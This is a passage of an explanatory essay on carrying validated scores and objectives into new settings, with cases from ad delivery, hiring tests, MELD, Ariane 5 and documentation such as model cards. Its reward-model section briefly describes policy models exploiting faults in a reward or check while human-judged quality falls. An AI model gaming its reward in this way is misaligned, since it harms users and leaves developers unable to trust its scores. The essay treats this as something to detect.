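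The re-ranking was exploratory, and engagement ranking had already chosen about half of the tweets in the pool. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The main comparison is still better evidence of whether an engagement objective suits political posts than the leaked memos are, because the data are public and each user rated both feeds.

None of this means that networks should go back to showing the newest posts first. In a 2018 presentation, a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that usage fell immediately wherever the company switched ranking off (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*). The employee also thought ranking had made online friendships shallower, but colleagues disputed this.

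### Job and housing advertisements

Advertising systems also predict what people will do, and they use the same machinery for shampoo and for job vacancies. Each time Facebook has space for an advertisement, it holds an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

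The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click on a job advertisement, and the system predicts that 2.2% of men and 1.8% of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, showing the advertisement is worth 4.4 cents for a man and 3.6 cents for a woman. If the rival advertisement is always worth 4 cents, every man sees the job advertisement and no woman does, although women are only 18% less likely to click. Real competition varies from user to user, so one group is rarely excluded completely.

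This sorting is convenient for everyone when the ad is for a country music album, but it may keep a woman from learning about a job she would have applied for. American law also prohibits discrimination in advertising for jobs, housing and credit.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested how Facebook delivered such advertisements. They spent over $8,500 on their own campaigns. The advertisements in each comparison ran at the same time, with the same audience and bidding strategy. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people it reaches, so they uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose public records include race. They took white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that they could infer race from Facebook's reports on location.

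| Advertisement | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Best albums of the year | 45% white |
| Best country albums | 80% white |
| Best hip-hop albums | 13% white |
| Lumber industry jobs | 72% white, 90% male |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% female |
| Taxi company jobs | 75% Black |
| Luxury homes to rent | 27% white |
| Cheap houses to buy | 49% white |

Competition from other advertisers can't explain the differences between the jobs, because all the job advertisements faced the same competition. In the housing results, advertisements for luxury rentals reached about the same share of Black users as a generic advertisement that linked to Google, so the unusual result was for cheap houses, whose advertisements reached more white users.

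Another experiment tested whether the skew came from users' clicks or from Facebook's predictions. The researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while software could still read the picture. Among all US users, the audience was roughly 60% men for the invisible male images and roughly 45% men for the invisible female images. People couldn't have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so an automatic classifier probably influenced who saw the advertisements.

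Predicted relevance and budget both skewed the audience by gender. The same advertisement reached an audience that was over 55% men on a very small budget and under 45% men on a large one, apparently because women cost more to reach. Switching off the relevance predictions would therefore not remove all of the skew. Ali and colleagues stress that they measured only their own advertisements and can't say how Facebook delivers advertisements for lumber jobs in general.

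### The settlement and its correction

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case. Meta agreed to stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements, to build a system that would reduce disparities in their delivery, and to pay a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* summarises the terms.

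The new Variance Reduction System compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the advertisements shown to the eligible audience over the past 30 days. The other is the group's share of the showings of this particular advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left| \text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g \right|$$

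If men and women each make up half of the eligible total, but an advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to shrink the gap. Meta had to keep the variance below 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, and by estimated race for 81% of them.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements for hair products, golf, university courses, insurance and financial services. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

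Outsiders can't see the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average of the corrected advertisements. This estimate may make the corrected advertisements look closer to the baseline than they are. Still, advertisements for golf and for hair products reached similar racial mixes once the system was on, which would be unlikely if the system had no effect.

On average, the corrected advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair advertisement, both groups saw it less often, so equality came partly from showing it to fewer people. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore resulted from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

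The targets can be misleading because they count showings rather than people. Showing a job advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. The targets also give every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings, so a company could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta did this.

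Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it seems to have done much less. The researchers ran the hair advertisement under each label, with three audiences for each. The audience it reached was 43–44% Black when it was labelled as housing and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, close to the 60–65% it reached with no correction. The content was the same each time, so the most likely explanation is that Meta applied a looser standard where no settlement required a strict one. This is only one advertisement, but it suggests that a correction may not work as well when it is extended to a new category, even if its name stays the same.

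The strict standard for housing was also temporary, as the U.S. government told the court in a letter that the settlement's term would end on 27 June 2026. Unless the agreement was extended, its variance targets no longer apply to Meta, though the Fair Housing Act still does.

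## How much old evidence carries over and what to test again

Testing every score again for every new use would be expensive, and the new test could easily be less reliable than the evidence it replaced. Personnel psychologists learned this from employment tests. From about 1925 until the 1970s, most of them believed that a test could predict job performance at one firm and fail at another where the job looked identical, because of differences too subtle to detect. This belief, called situational specificity, meant that each employer had to pay for its own validation study. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed instead that the tests might work about equally well everywhere, and that the results differed mainly because the studies were small.

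### What a small study can find

A validation study of an employment test usually reports the correlation between people's test scores and their later performance at work, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the true correlation is $\rho$ and the study covers $N$ people, the result will typically miss the truth by about one standard error:

$$SE = \frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

With a true correlation of 0.25 and 68 people, the standard error is 0.9375/8.19, or about 0.11. Roughly two-thirds of such studies will produce a correlation between 0.14 and 0.36, and the others will be further off. A test could look more than twice as good at one firm as at another when it is equally good at both. A correlation in a study of this size has to reach about 0.24 to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. Only slightly more than half of these studies would reach it, so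 nearly half of the employers would conclude that a useful test had failed.

DeGeest and Schmidt (2011), in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology*, describe 16 studies of one kind of clerical test, each from a different organisation. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and half were statistically significant. Sampling error explained 98% of the variation. An employer who wanted a standard error of 0.05 would need about 350 people in the same job, which many firms don't have.

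Situational specificity can also be tested more directly, by repeating studies in a single workplace. If differences between workplaces caused the conflicting results, these studies should agree. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, cite two investigations in which they did not. Results from one setting varied about as much as results from different settings usually do, and sampling error accounted for all of the variation. In a large collection of studies, sampling error and other flaws, such as unreliable performance ratings, explained 82% of the variation on average. Schmidt and colleagues attributed the other 18% to flaws they couldn't correct for, but some of it could equally be real differences between workplaces.

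### Lower estimates and a wider spread

In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the average correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered it to 0.31. The disagreement is about a correction for range restriction. Employers can rate only the people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. This makes the correlation look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust it upwards.

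Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that earlier adjustments for the restricted range of scores were too large. Researchers had estimated the restriction from studies that tested applicants, then applied that estimate to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom firms had hired by other means and whose scores were usually not much restricted.

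Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues accept this but think it requires unusual conditions, in which the test correlates above 0.70 with the original hiring method and the firm hired no more than a tenth of its applicants. Critics also object that a lack of good data on restriction is not evidence that none occurred. Both sides agree that the tests predict performance to some extent.

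The studies behind the 1998 figure are now at least 50 years old, and many covered manufacturing jobs. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which gives an average of 0.23. One suggested reason is that employers now also value teamwork, which depends less on mental ability. If so, the evidence for one of the most studied predictors in psychology became out of date because the target changed.

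An employer who wants to borrow a test needs to know both its average validity and how much that validity varies from place to place. Sackett and colleagues put the standard deviation of the true correlation at 0.14 for ability tests and 0.19 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions. The correlation for structured interviews averages 0.42, but it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Some of this spread comes from differences in how well employers design their interviews.

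The spread determines how much weight a local study deserves. In the simplest Bayesian method for combining it with earlier results, the local result gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

and the average of the earlier studies gets the rest. Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true correlation across settings, and $s$ is the standard error of the local study. Suppose a firm tests 68 employees and finds a correlation of only 0.10, compared with an average of 0.31 elsewhere. The standard error is 0.12. If $\tau$ is 0.14, the local result gets 58% of the weight and the best estimate is 0.19. If $\tau$ is 0.01, as DeGeest and Schmidt report for the clerical tests, the local result gets less than 1% and the best estimate stays at 0.31.

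This calculation requires many earlier studies, because one or two aren't enough to estimate how much results vary between settings. Reward models and feed-ranking objectives rarely have that many studies, so their users can't assume the variation is small.

### The case for testing in every hospital

Medical researchers who study machine-learning models have come close to reviving situational specificity. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's success at a few outside hospitals doesn't show that it will work at the next one. They want each hospital to test a model before using it and regularly afterwards.

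The main example is a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems. Later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic has since announced that it will fit the new version to each hospital's patients.

Youssef and colleagues think models are especially hard to transfer when they use "operational inputs", which describe how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's body. The sepsis model seems to have used one. According to *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024), it apparently counted orders for antimicrobial drugs, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. Hospitals can differ in how early doctors place these orders. The model also performed badly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and at least one large academic hospital had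 to switch it off. Hellmeier and colleagues caution that differences in study design probably explain part of the gap in AUROC.

Ability tests give everyone similar questions, and the hiring studies measure whether people with higher scores tend to do better work. The correlations in these studies would be the same if every predicted probability were ten times too high, so they support borrowing a ranking from a well-studied test but give no reason to trust a borrowed probability or cut-off. The hospital studies, by contrast, examine predictions that depend on local practice, although one product's disappointing results can't show how often models fail to transfer. Youssef and colleagues also cite a study of a mortality model at 179 American hospitals, where differences in the data between hospitals significantly affected its performance.

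Hospitals can't escape sampling error either. A poor result from a small local test may be bad luck, and so may a good one.

### Borrowing a study under the Uniform Guidelines

The US government's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures took a middle position. Four federal agencies adopted them in 1978. They required evidence of validity from employers whose hiring methods screened out a disproportionate share of a racial, ethnic or sex group. An employer could borrow a study linking test scores to job performance if it met three conditions:

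- The study met the Guidelines' technical standards and clearly showed that the test was valid.
- Analyses of both jobs showed that the people in them did substantially the same major work.
- The study examined fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that made up a significant part of the borrower's labour market, or such evidence was not yet feasible to obtain and the employer met further requirements.

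Even then, the employer could not rely on the study if another difference was likely to affect validity significantly. The second condition avoids much of the small-sample problem, because an employer can compare what two groups of workers do without estimating a correlation again.

The Guidelines are losing their official support. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations, effective 31 July. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law for private employers, has asked the White House to review a proposal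 to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Justice Department objects to the legal theory behind the Guidelines, and the three conditions would still be reasonable to check in a borrowed study.

### MELD, a score that moved successfully

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) is a good example of a successful move. Researchers built it in 2000 to predict death within three months among patients receiving a shunt, a channel that carries blood past a scarred liver. The standard version uses three blood tests:

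$$\text{MELD} = 9.57\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 11.2\ln(\text{INR}) + 6.43$$

Creatinine reflects how well the kidneys work, bilirubin how well the liver clears waste, and INR how slowly the blood clots. Values below 1 count as 1, so the lowest score is 6. A patient with a creatinine of 2, a bilirubin of 3 and an INR of 1.5 scores 22.

In 2001 researchers tested the MELD score in patients with a wider range of liver diseases. Another team tested it on the American transplant waiting list, without the original term for the cause of the disease, and published its results in 2003. The United States began using MELD to allocate livers in February 2002. Until then, American doctors had sorted patients into broad categories of severity and ranked patients within each category by how long they had waited.

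This move changed the population and the decision but hardly changed the target. Doctors still wanted to know who was likely to die within three months, and the new policy was to give livers to those patients first. The ventilator plans, by contrast, relied on SOFA, which was not designed to predict death.

The next table shows how well the original MELD ranked patients by their risk of death within about three months in later tests.

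| Patients on a waiting list | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Earlier studies in the United States and Europe | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| Alberta, 320 adults | 0.79 |
| Hannover, 818 patients | 0.74 |
| Hannover, the 234 patients with cirrhosis | 0.64 |
| Heidelberg, 168 adults | 0.79 |

The first two rows come from *Validation of the Model of End-Stage Liver Disease for Liver Transplant Allocation* (Burak, Meeberg and colleagues, 2016). Among the Alberta patients, MELD was much better than the Canadian system then in use (AUROC 0.59), which relied on whether patients were at home, on a ward or in intensive care. It was no better than the older Child-Pugh score (0.78). MELD's advantage is that it needs only laboratory results, whereas Child-Pugh also requires a doctor to judge how severe some symptoms are. MELD was less accurate over a full year, with an AUROC of 0.70.

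Salinas Saldaña, Schrem and colleagues (2017) point out in *Prognostic Abilities and Quality Assessment of Models* that Germany adopted MELD in December 2006 without first testing it on German patients. Their Hannover study came a decade later. Its result for cirrhosis looks worrying but is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.74, so the true figure could be close to guessing or close to the result for all patients. The Heidelberg figure in *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* (Putri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is even less certain, because only 16 patients died within three months of joining the list.

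### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Quante, Benckert and colleagues (2012), in *Experience Since MELD Implementation*, report that deaths on the waiting list fell after the switch to MELD. In Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, one-year mortality on the list was 20% in 2002–2005 and 10% in 2007. At their hospital in Leipzig, it fell from 18% in the year before MELD to 10% in the year after. Deaths on the American list also declined steadily after 2002.

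These comparisons don't prove that MELD saved lives. No similar group of patients stayed under the old rules, and other things changed at about the same time. In Leipzig, the share of transplanted livers that fell short of the usual quality standards rose from 24% to 60%. A hospital that accepts more of these livers can operate sooner whichever score it uses. In the United States, doctors also put fewer patients on the list. The new policy also gave more priority to urgent cases, so any reasonable measure of urgency, perhaps including the Child-Pugh score, might have reduced deaths.

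Some patients who would have died waiting may also have died after a transplant instead, since surgeons were now operating on sicker people. In a German study of 462 patients after the change, 75.8% survived the first year after a transplant, but only 53% of those with a MELD score of 30 or more did. Survival stayed about the same in Leipzig and in the United States. A fair comparison would count every death after a patient joined the list, whether or not the patient got a liver.

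Even so, the fall in deaths on the waiting list was large, happened in more than one country, and was what the policy was meant to achieve. MELD probably helped, although nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

### Why MELD needed revising

The United States added blood sodium to the score in 2016 because low sodium independently predicts death. In 2023 it adopted MELD 3.0, which adds sex and albumin, a protein made by the liver. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* (Kalluru, Onteddu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2016 version had become less accurate as hepatitis C declined and fatty liver disease became more common.

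MELD had also underestimated the risk for women. They tend to have less muscle and therefore less creatinine, so they got lower scores than equally ill men. MELD 3.0 gives women 1.33 extra points. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new version raised the AUROC in the United States only from 0.862 to 0.869, but that early studies estimated it would prevent at least 20 waiting-list deaths a year. A developer who looked only at the overall AUROC might have dismissed the revision as trivial.

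MELD 3.0, the latest version, won't necessarily work everywhere. Putri and colleagues found a figure of 0.81 for it in Heidelberg and cite 0.56 for a group of patients in South Korea. In March 2025, Germany switched to a different revision with weights based on European data.

### Local calibration for a new population

When a score is used on new people, the first thing to check is whether it predicts the right number of outcomes. The measure is the number of outcomes observed divided by the number predicted, so 1 is a perfect match. The precision of this ratio depends mainly on how many people have the outcome, and much less on the size of the study. The table assumes a base rate of 10% and shows the 95% range of the ratio for a score that matches perfectly.

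| Outcomes observed | People needed | Range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | 0.69 to 1.45 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.83 to 1.20 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.88 to 1.14 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

Suppose a hospital decides in advance that it can tolerate a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. With fewer than about 70 outcomes, even a perfect match would leave a range too wide to fit within those limits, so 100 is a sensible minimum. The hospital could check the results after 100 outcomes and again after 200, roughly the number that a precise calibration curve requires. It would accept the score if the whole range falls within the limits and recalibrate if the whole range falls outside them. If the range still crosses a limit at 200, the hospital should recalibrate anyway, since that takes little effort.

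These numbers apply to each group that matters, because the overall ratio can be 1 even when predictions are too high for men and too low for women. If the records already exist, the test takes little more than an analyst's time. Otherwise, the main obstacle is the wait for new records. A clinic that sees 500 patients a year would take two years to record 100 outcomes at a 10% base rate, so small clinics may need to pool their data with similar ones.

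### Checking a score against the real target

A proxy can be tested for a new target by measuring the target independently of the proxy and comparing it across groups with the same score, as with the care-management algorithm. A hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost could have doctors who haven't seen the scores read the full records of patients near the cut-off and rate how much care each one needs.

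To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, the hospital needs about $16/d^2$ patients in each. That is 64 per group for a gap of half a standard deviation and 400 for a gap of one-fifth. If reading a record takes 20 minutes, the 800 records in the larger study take about 270 hours. The hospital could start with 64 per group and stop if the gap is already clear, because the remedy is then to predict a different outcome.

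The sample should also include some people whom the score would reject. An employer or landlord can include them by accepting a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off, though this will lead to some bad hires or unpaid rent.

### Costs and benefits for a new decision

When a prediction serves a new decision, its users need to know whether acting on it does more good than harm at the new threshold. A standard measure is net benefit:

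$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $t$ is the threshold. The last fraction is the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss. Doing nothing has a net benefit of 0. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people will have the outcome.

| Threshold | People flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 people |
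|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 80 | 220 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

Using the score at the lower threshold is as good as finding 56 true cases with no false alarms, but using it at the higher threshold is worse than ignoring it. Someone who knew only that the score worked well at the lower threshold would not expect this.

The second result is uncertain, though, because only 50 people were flagged. The share with the outcome was 40%, but the 95% range is about 26% to 54%, and the score would be useful above the 50% threshold. Flagging 200 people would narrow the range to about 33% to 47%, but would require scoring 4,000 people, since only one in 20 scores this high. Testing can stop once the range no longer includes the threshold. The calculation is quick, but choosing the threshold means asking the people who will bear each kind of mistake how bad it is.

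Net benefit also assumes that the action works. If nobody knows whether it does, only a trial can settle the question. To detect a fall in reoffending from 40% to 30%, for example, a randomised trial needs about 350 people in each group. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. When randomising individuals is impractical, regions can adopt the new policy in random order. If transplant regions had adopted MELD this way, researchers would know much more about how many lives it saved.

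### Silent trials in a new environment

In a silent trial, a system runs in its new setting and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Youssef and colleagues recommend silent trials for hospitals, which can then compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. The trial can reveal faults that don't show up in old records, such as missing data or late predictions. Hellmeier and colleagues cite at least two studies in which the sepsis model's predictions often came too late. A silent trial would show how many alerts came after a doctor had already ordered treatment.

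The rarer serious failures have to be, the longer the trial must run. If a system has no serious failures in $n$ independent cases, its true failure rate is probably below $3/n$. That limit is 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. The trial should also include nights, weekends and staff changes, since 3,000 cases from one quiet month may miss the conditions in which the system fails. A serious failure should stop the trial, and the count should start again after the repair. One drawback of the trial is that patients go without a useful system while the hospital tests it.

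Silent trials are less informative about systems that act. In a silent trial, a robot doesn't carry out its proposed moves, so engineers can't see what would have happened next. They can still use the reward function to score recordings of good and bad behaviour, and check that the good behaviour scores higher. They then need a simulator or a closed-off area where the robot can pursue the reward without doing damage.

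### Trial runs for reward models

Developers who have only used a reward model to judge outputs should do a trial training run before they fully train on it. The trial should use the policy model they intend to train, because a reward model that suits one policy model may not suit another. They can save money by using fewer prompts, but they should optimise at least as hard as they plan to in the full run, because quality often rises at first and falls only under heavier optimisation.

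At several points in the trial, people compare the new answers with the starting model's answers without knowing which is which. With 800 comparisons at each point, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split. Five such points require 4,000 comparisons, or 200 hours of work at three minutes each, not counting training.

Developers should stop if the win rate falls at two points in a row while the reward model's score keeps rising. They can then go back to the version with the highest measured win rate, but they should judge it again with new comparisons because that win rate was probably partly luck.

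A stronger automatic check, such as hidden tests for code or a more capable AI judge for essays, can replace most of the human work. The check must not have contributed to the training reward, or the policy model may already have learned to exploit its faults. People should also judge a random sample of perhaps 200 answers to see whether their judgments match the check's results. If they usually match at the start but not at the end, the check's later results are unreliable.

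### How often to repeat the tests

Hellmeier and colleagues describe three kinds of trigger for retesting a medical model. The first is a fixed schedule, with frequent tests initially and fewer later if little changes. The second is a specific event, such as a safety incident or a new clinical procedure. The third is continuous monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, which can detect a change before enough outcomes have accumulated to measure its effect. The framework depends on hospitals collecting confirmed outcomes cheaply, ideally automatically. Most of the researchers are affiliated with x-cardiac, a Berlin company, and they wrote partly from a manufacturer's point of view.

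Later tests can be harder to interpret than the first one, because people have started acting on the score. In Heidelberg, 38 of the 206 patients received a liver within three months of joining the list, and Putri and colleagues had to exclude them when testing the scores. MELD had helped select those patients, and nobody knows how many would have died without a transplant. Hospitals can't withhold livers to find out. Where the stakes are lower, as with appointment reminders, an organisation can ignore the score for a small random share of people and see what happens to them.

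A hospital that adjusts a model to fit its own patients has to test the adjusted model on patients whose data it didn't use for the adjustment. The adjusted model is a new version, so another hospital can't rely on the test results unless it knows which version was tested.

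## Records of origin and intended use, and who must act on them

An organisation that reuses an objective function needs to know which version was tested and under what conditions the results hold. Rocket and car engineers have worked on how to pass on this information, and one of their standard lessons comes from an expensive accident.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The fault lay in its two identical guidance units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. It was a validated component that people had moved to a new environment, though not an objective function. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces what happened.

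1. A routine that aligns the units before launch kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 needed this so that a countdown could resume quickly after a late hold, which had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had no use for it.
2. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number grew too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down.
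4. The backup unit had already shut down a fraction of a second earlier, for the same reason.
5. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket then broke apart.

The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow, but they protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right for Ariane 4, because the rocket's flight path, rather than the software, kept those three values in range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value that later overflowed had peaked at 8,000 on Ariane 4. Five times that is 40,000, which no longer fits.

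The reasoning behind the decision was hard to find because the source code didn't explain it and the volume of documents hid it from outside reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements, so nobody tested the units against that trajectory. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. The board saw "a definite risk in assuming" that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment.

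The board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", a list of the restrictions that follow from how it was built. Such a list would not have saved the rocket unless someone had compared it with the new trajectory. The board therefore recommended that engineers state all restrictions on use, identify the assumptions hidden in the code, and also put trajectory data into specifications and tests. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of its response, promises that equipment makers will tell the rocket's designers how their devices behave and fail, and that the designers will tell the makers how they mean to use them.

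### Components built out of context

Car parts suppliers face this problem all the time, because they often don't know which car a part will go into. In ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, such a part is a "safety element out of context". ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electronics industry association, explains how it works for software. The supplier guesses what a car will require of the part, builds and tests it to meet those requirements, and writes a safety manual. The manual lists the guesses, along with "assumptions of use", which are conditions the buyer must meet. The buyer, known as the integrator, then has to do four things:

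- check that the supplier's guesses match what this car needs
- make sure that the assumptions of use hold
- add safety measures, or reject the part, if either check fails
- follow the manual, and justify any departure from it.

The supplier's evidence counts only if the assumptions hold. Microchip, for example, requires integrators who use its chips in safety-related car systems to fulfil every assumption listed in its manual.

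Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, express this as a contract with two parts:

$$C = \langle A, G \rangle$$

A contract states that a component guarantees $G$ if its surroundings satisfy the assumptions $A$. For the Ariane unit, $A$ would include "the horizontal-velocity number stays below 32,768", and $G$ would be "the unit keeps sending correct data". Strong contracts contain assumptions that must hold in every setting, while weak contracts add guarantees that apply only in some settings. For instance, a reward model might always need English text but have been shown to be 79% accurate only on answers from one policy model. Developers attach the supporting tests to each contract, so a later user can see which evidence no longer applies when an assumption fails.

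A related standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for some situations. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) applies it to software that plans a car's path by repeatedly choosing the movement with the lowest predicted value of an objective function. The supplier documents its assumptions about the car and the conditions that can trigger bad behaviour. The carmaker then checks whether those assumptions are valid for the whole vehicle.

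ZVEI warns that buyers using this method can easily overlook the effort that integration takes. Šljivo and colleagues find that the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, lacks guidance on how to reuse parts and their evidence systematically. It explains out-of-context parts in a volume that is only informative and has been due for revision since 2024. A supplier can list only the assumptions it has noticed. The Ariane engineers, for example, might have written down the 16-bit limit and still forgotten that the alignment routine ran during flight.

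### Records proposed for AI

The best-known record for AI is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. This short document accompanies a trained model and covers its intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, training data, test results for different groups, and known limitations. A good card for a risk score would give a hospital most of the information it needs before testing the score locally.

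Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a card isn't enough for systems that keep changing after release. A developer could issue a new card with every version and still not explain why it chose an objective, what it expected to happen, or what evidence would change its mind. A Reward Report has six sections:

- basic details of the system and its owner
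- the goal, the measures included in the reward, and any known ways of exploiting it
- the people and institutions affected, and how they can contest a decision
- the technical details, including how the designers weighted the parts of the reward
- the tests, and how far their results apply to real use
- a maintenance plan with review dates, events that trigger an early review, and a log of changes.

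In the second section, developers also list "oversight metrics", which they watch but keep out of the reward. Facebook could have listed users' survey ratings this way when it began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions". Falling ratings would then have triggered a review even while the interactions it counted were rising. A group of affected people can also trigger a review if they have the right to demand an audit.

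Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report with help from the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could flag inappropriate or biased replies, and Meta planned to use their feedback to update the model. In the report, Gilbert and colleagues ask which measures count as success, such as conversation length or the ratio of negative to positive feedback. The choice matters because a conversation can run long when the user enjoys it or when the chatbot keeps misunderstanding. They also ask how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its public operation. A description of the model alone would not settle these questions.

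A software bill of materials is a lineage record that lists every component of a product with its version, so that a company can find all its affected products when someone discovers a fault. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. These lists are good for tracing origins but can leave out the purpose of each component. They can also omit reward models altogether, since a reward model used in training isn't part of the finished chatbot. The reward model's faults may still affect the chatbot's behavior, so a useful lineage record would name every reward model that influenced the chatbot's training, as well as the files in the final product.

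### A sample entry

The three kinds of record can be combined. For example, a travel insurer might want to train a chatbot with a reward model that a software company built to choose among customer-service answers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | SupportRank 2.1, March 2026, with a checksum to identify the exact file |
| Origin | An open chat model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 60,000 comparisons by 45 paid annotators |
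| Target and proxy | Target: the customer's problem is solved. Proxy: the answer an annotator preferred |
| Validated use | Choosing the best of up to 16 answers to questions about accounting software |
| Evidence | Agreed with annotators on 79% of 2,000 new pairs |
| Assumptions of use | English only; answers under 300 words; scores compared only between answers to the same prompt |
| Known fault | Chooses the longer of two equally correct answers 64% of the time |
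| Not tested | Training a policy model; advice about money, law or health |
| Proposed use | Training a chatbot to answer questions about travel claims |
| What changes | Population, environment and role |
| Evidence needed | A trial training run with the insurer's own model and blind comparisons; claims staff check 200 answers for false statements about cover |
| Stop and review if | People prefer the new answers less often at two checks in a row while scores rise; the average answer passes 300 words; either model changes version |
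| Decision | The head of claims approves the use, can withdraw it, and reviews it after six months |

The reward model gives higher scores to long answers, so training will probably lengthen the chatbot's answers beyond the 300 words for which there is evidence. With this warning, the insurer can anticipate the problem before running any test, and could penalise length from the start. It would not have known to do so from a vaguer warning, such as "the model may contain biases".

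The software company can fill in the top eight rows without knowing anything about insurance. Only the insurer can fill in the rest.

### Whether anyone fills in the records

*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports that about a third of the models on Hugging Face, the largest open collection of AI models, had no model card in December 2025 (753,881 of 2,305,649).

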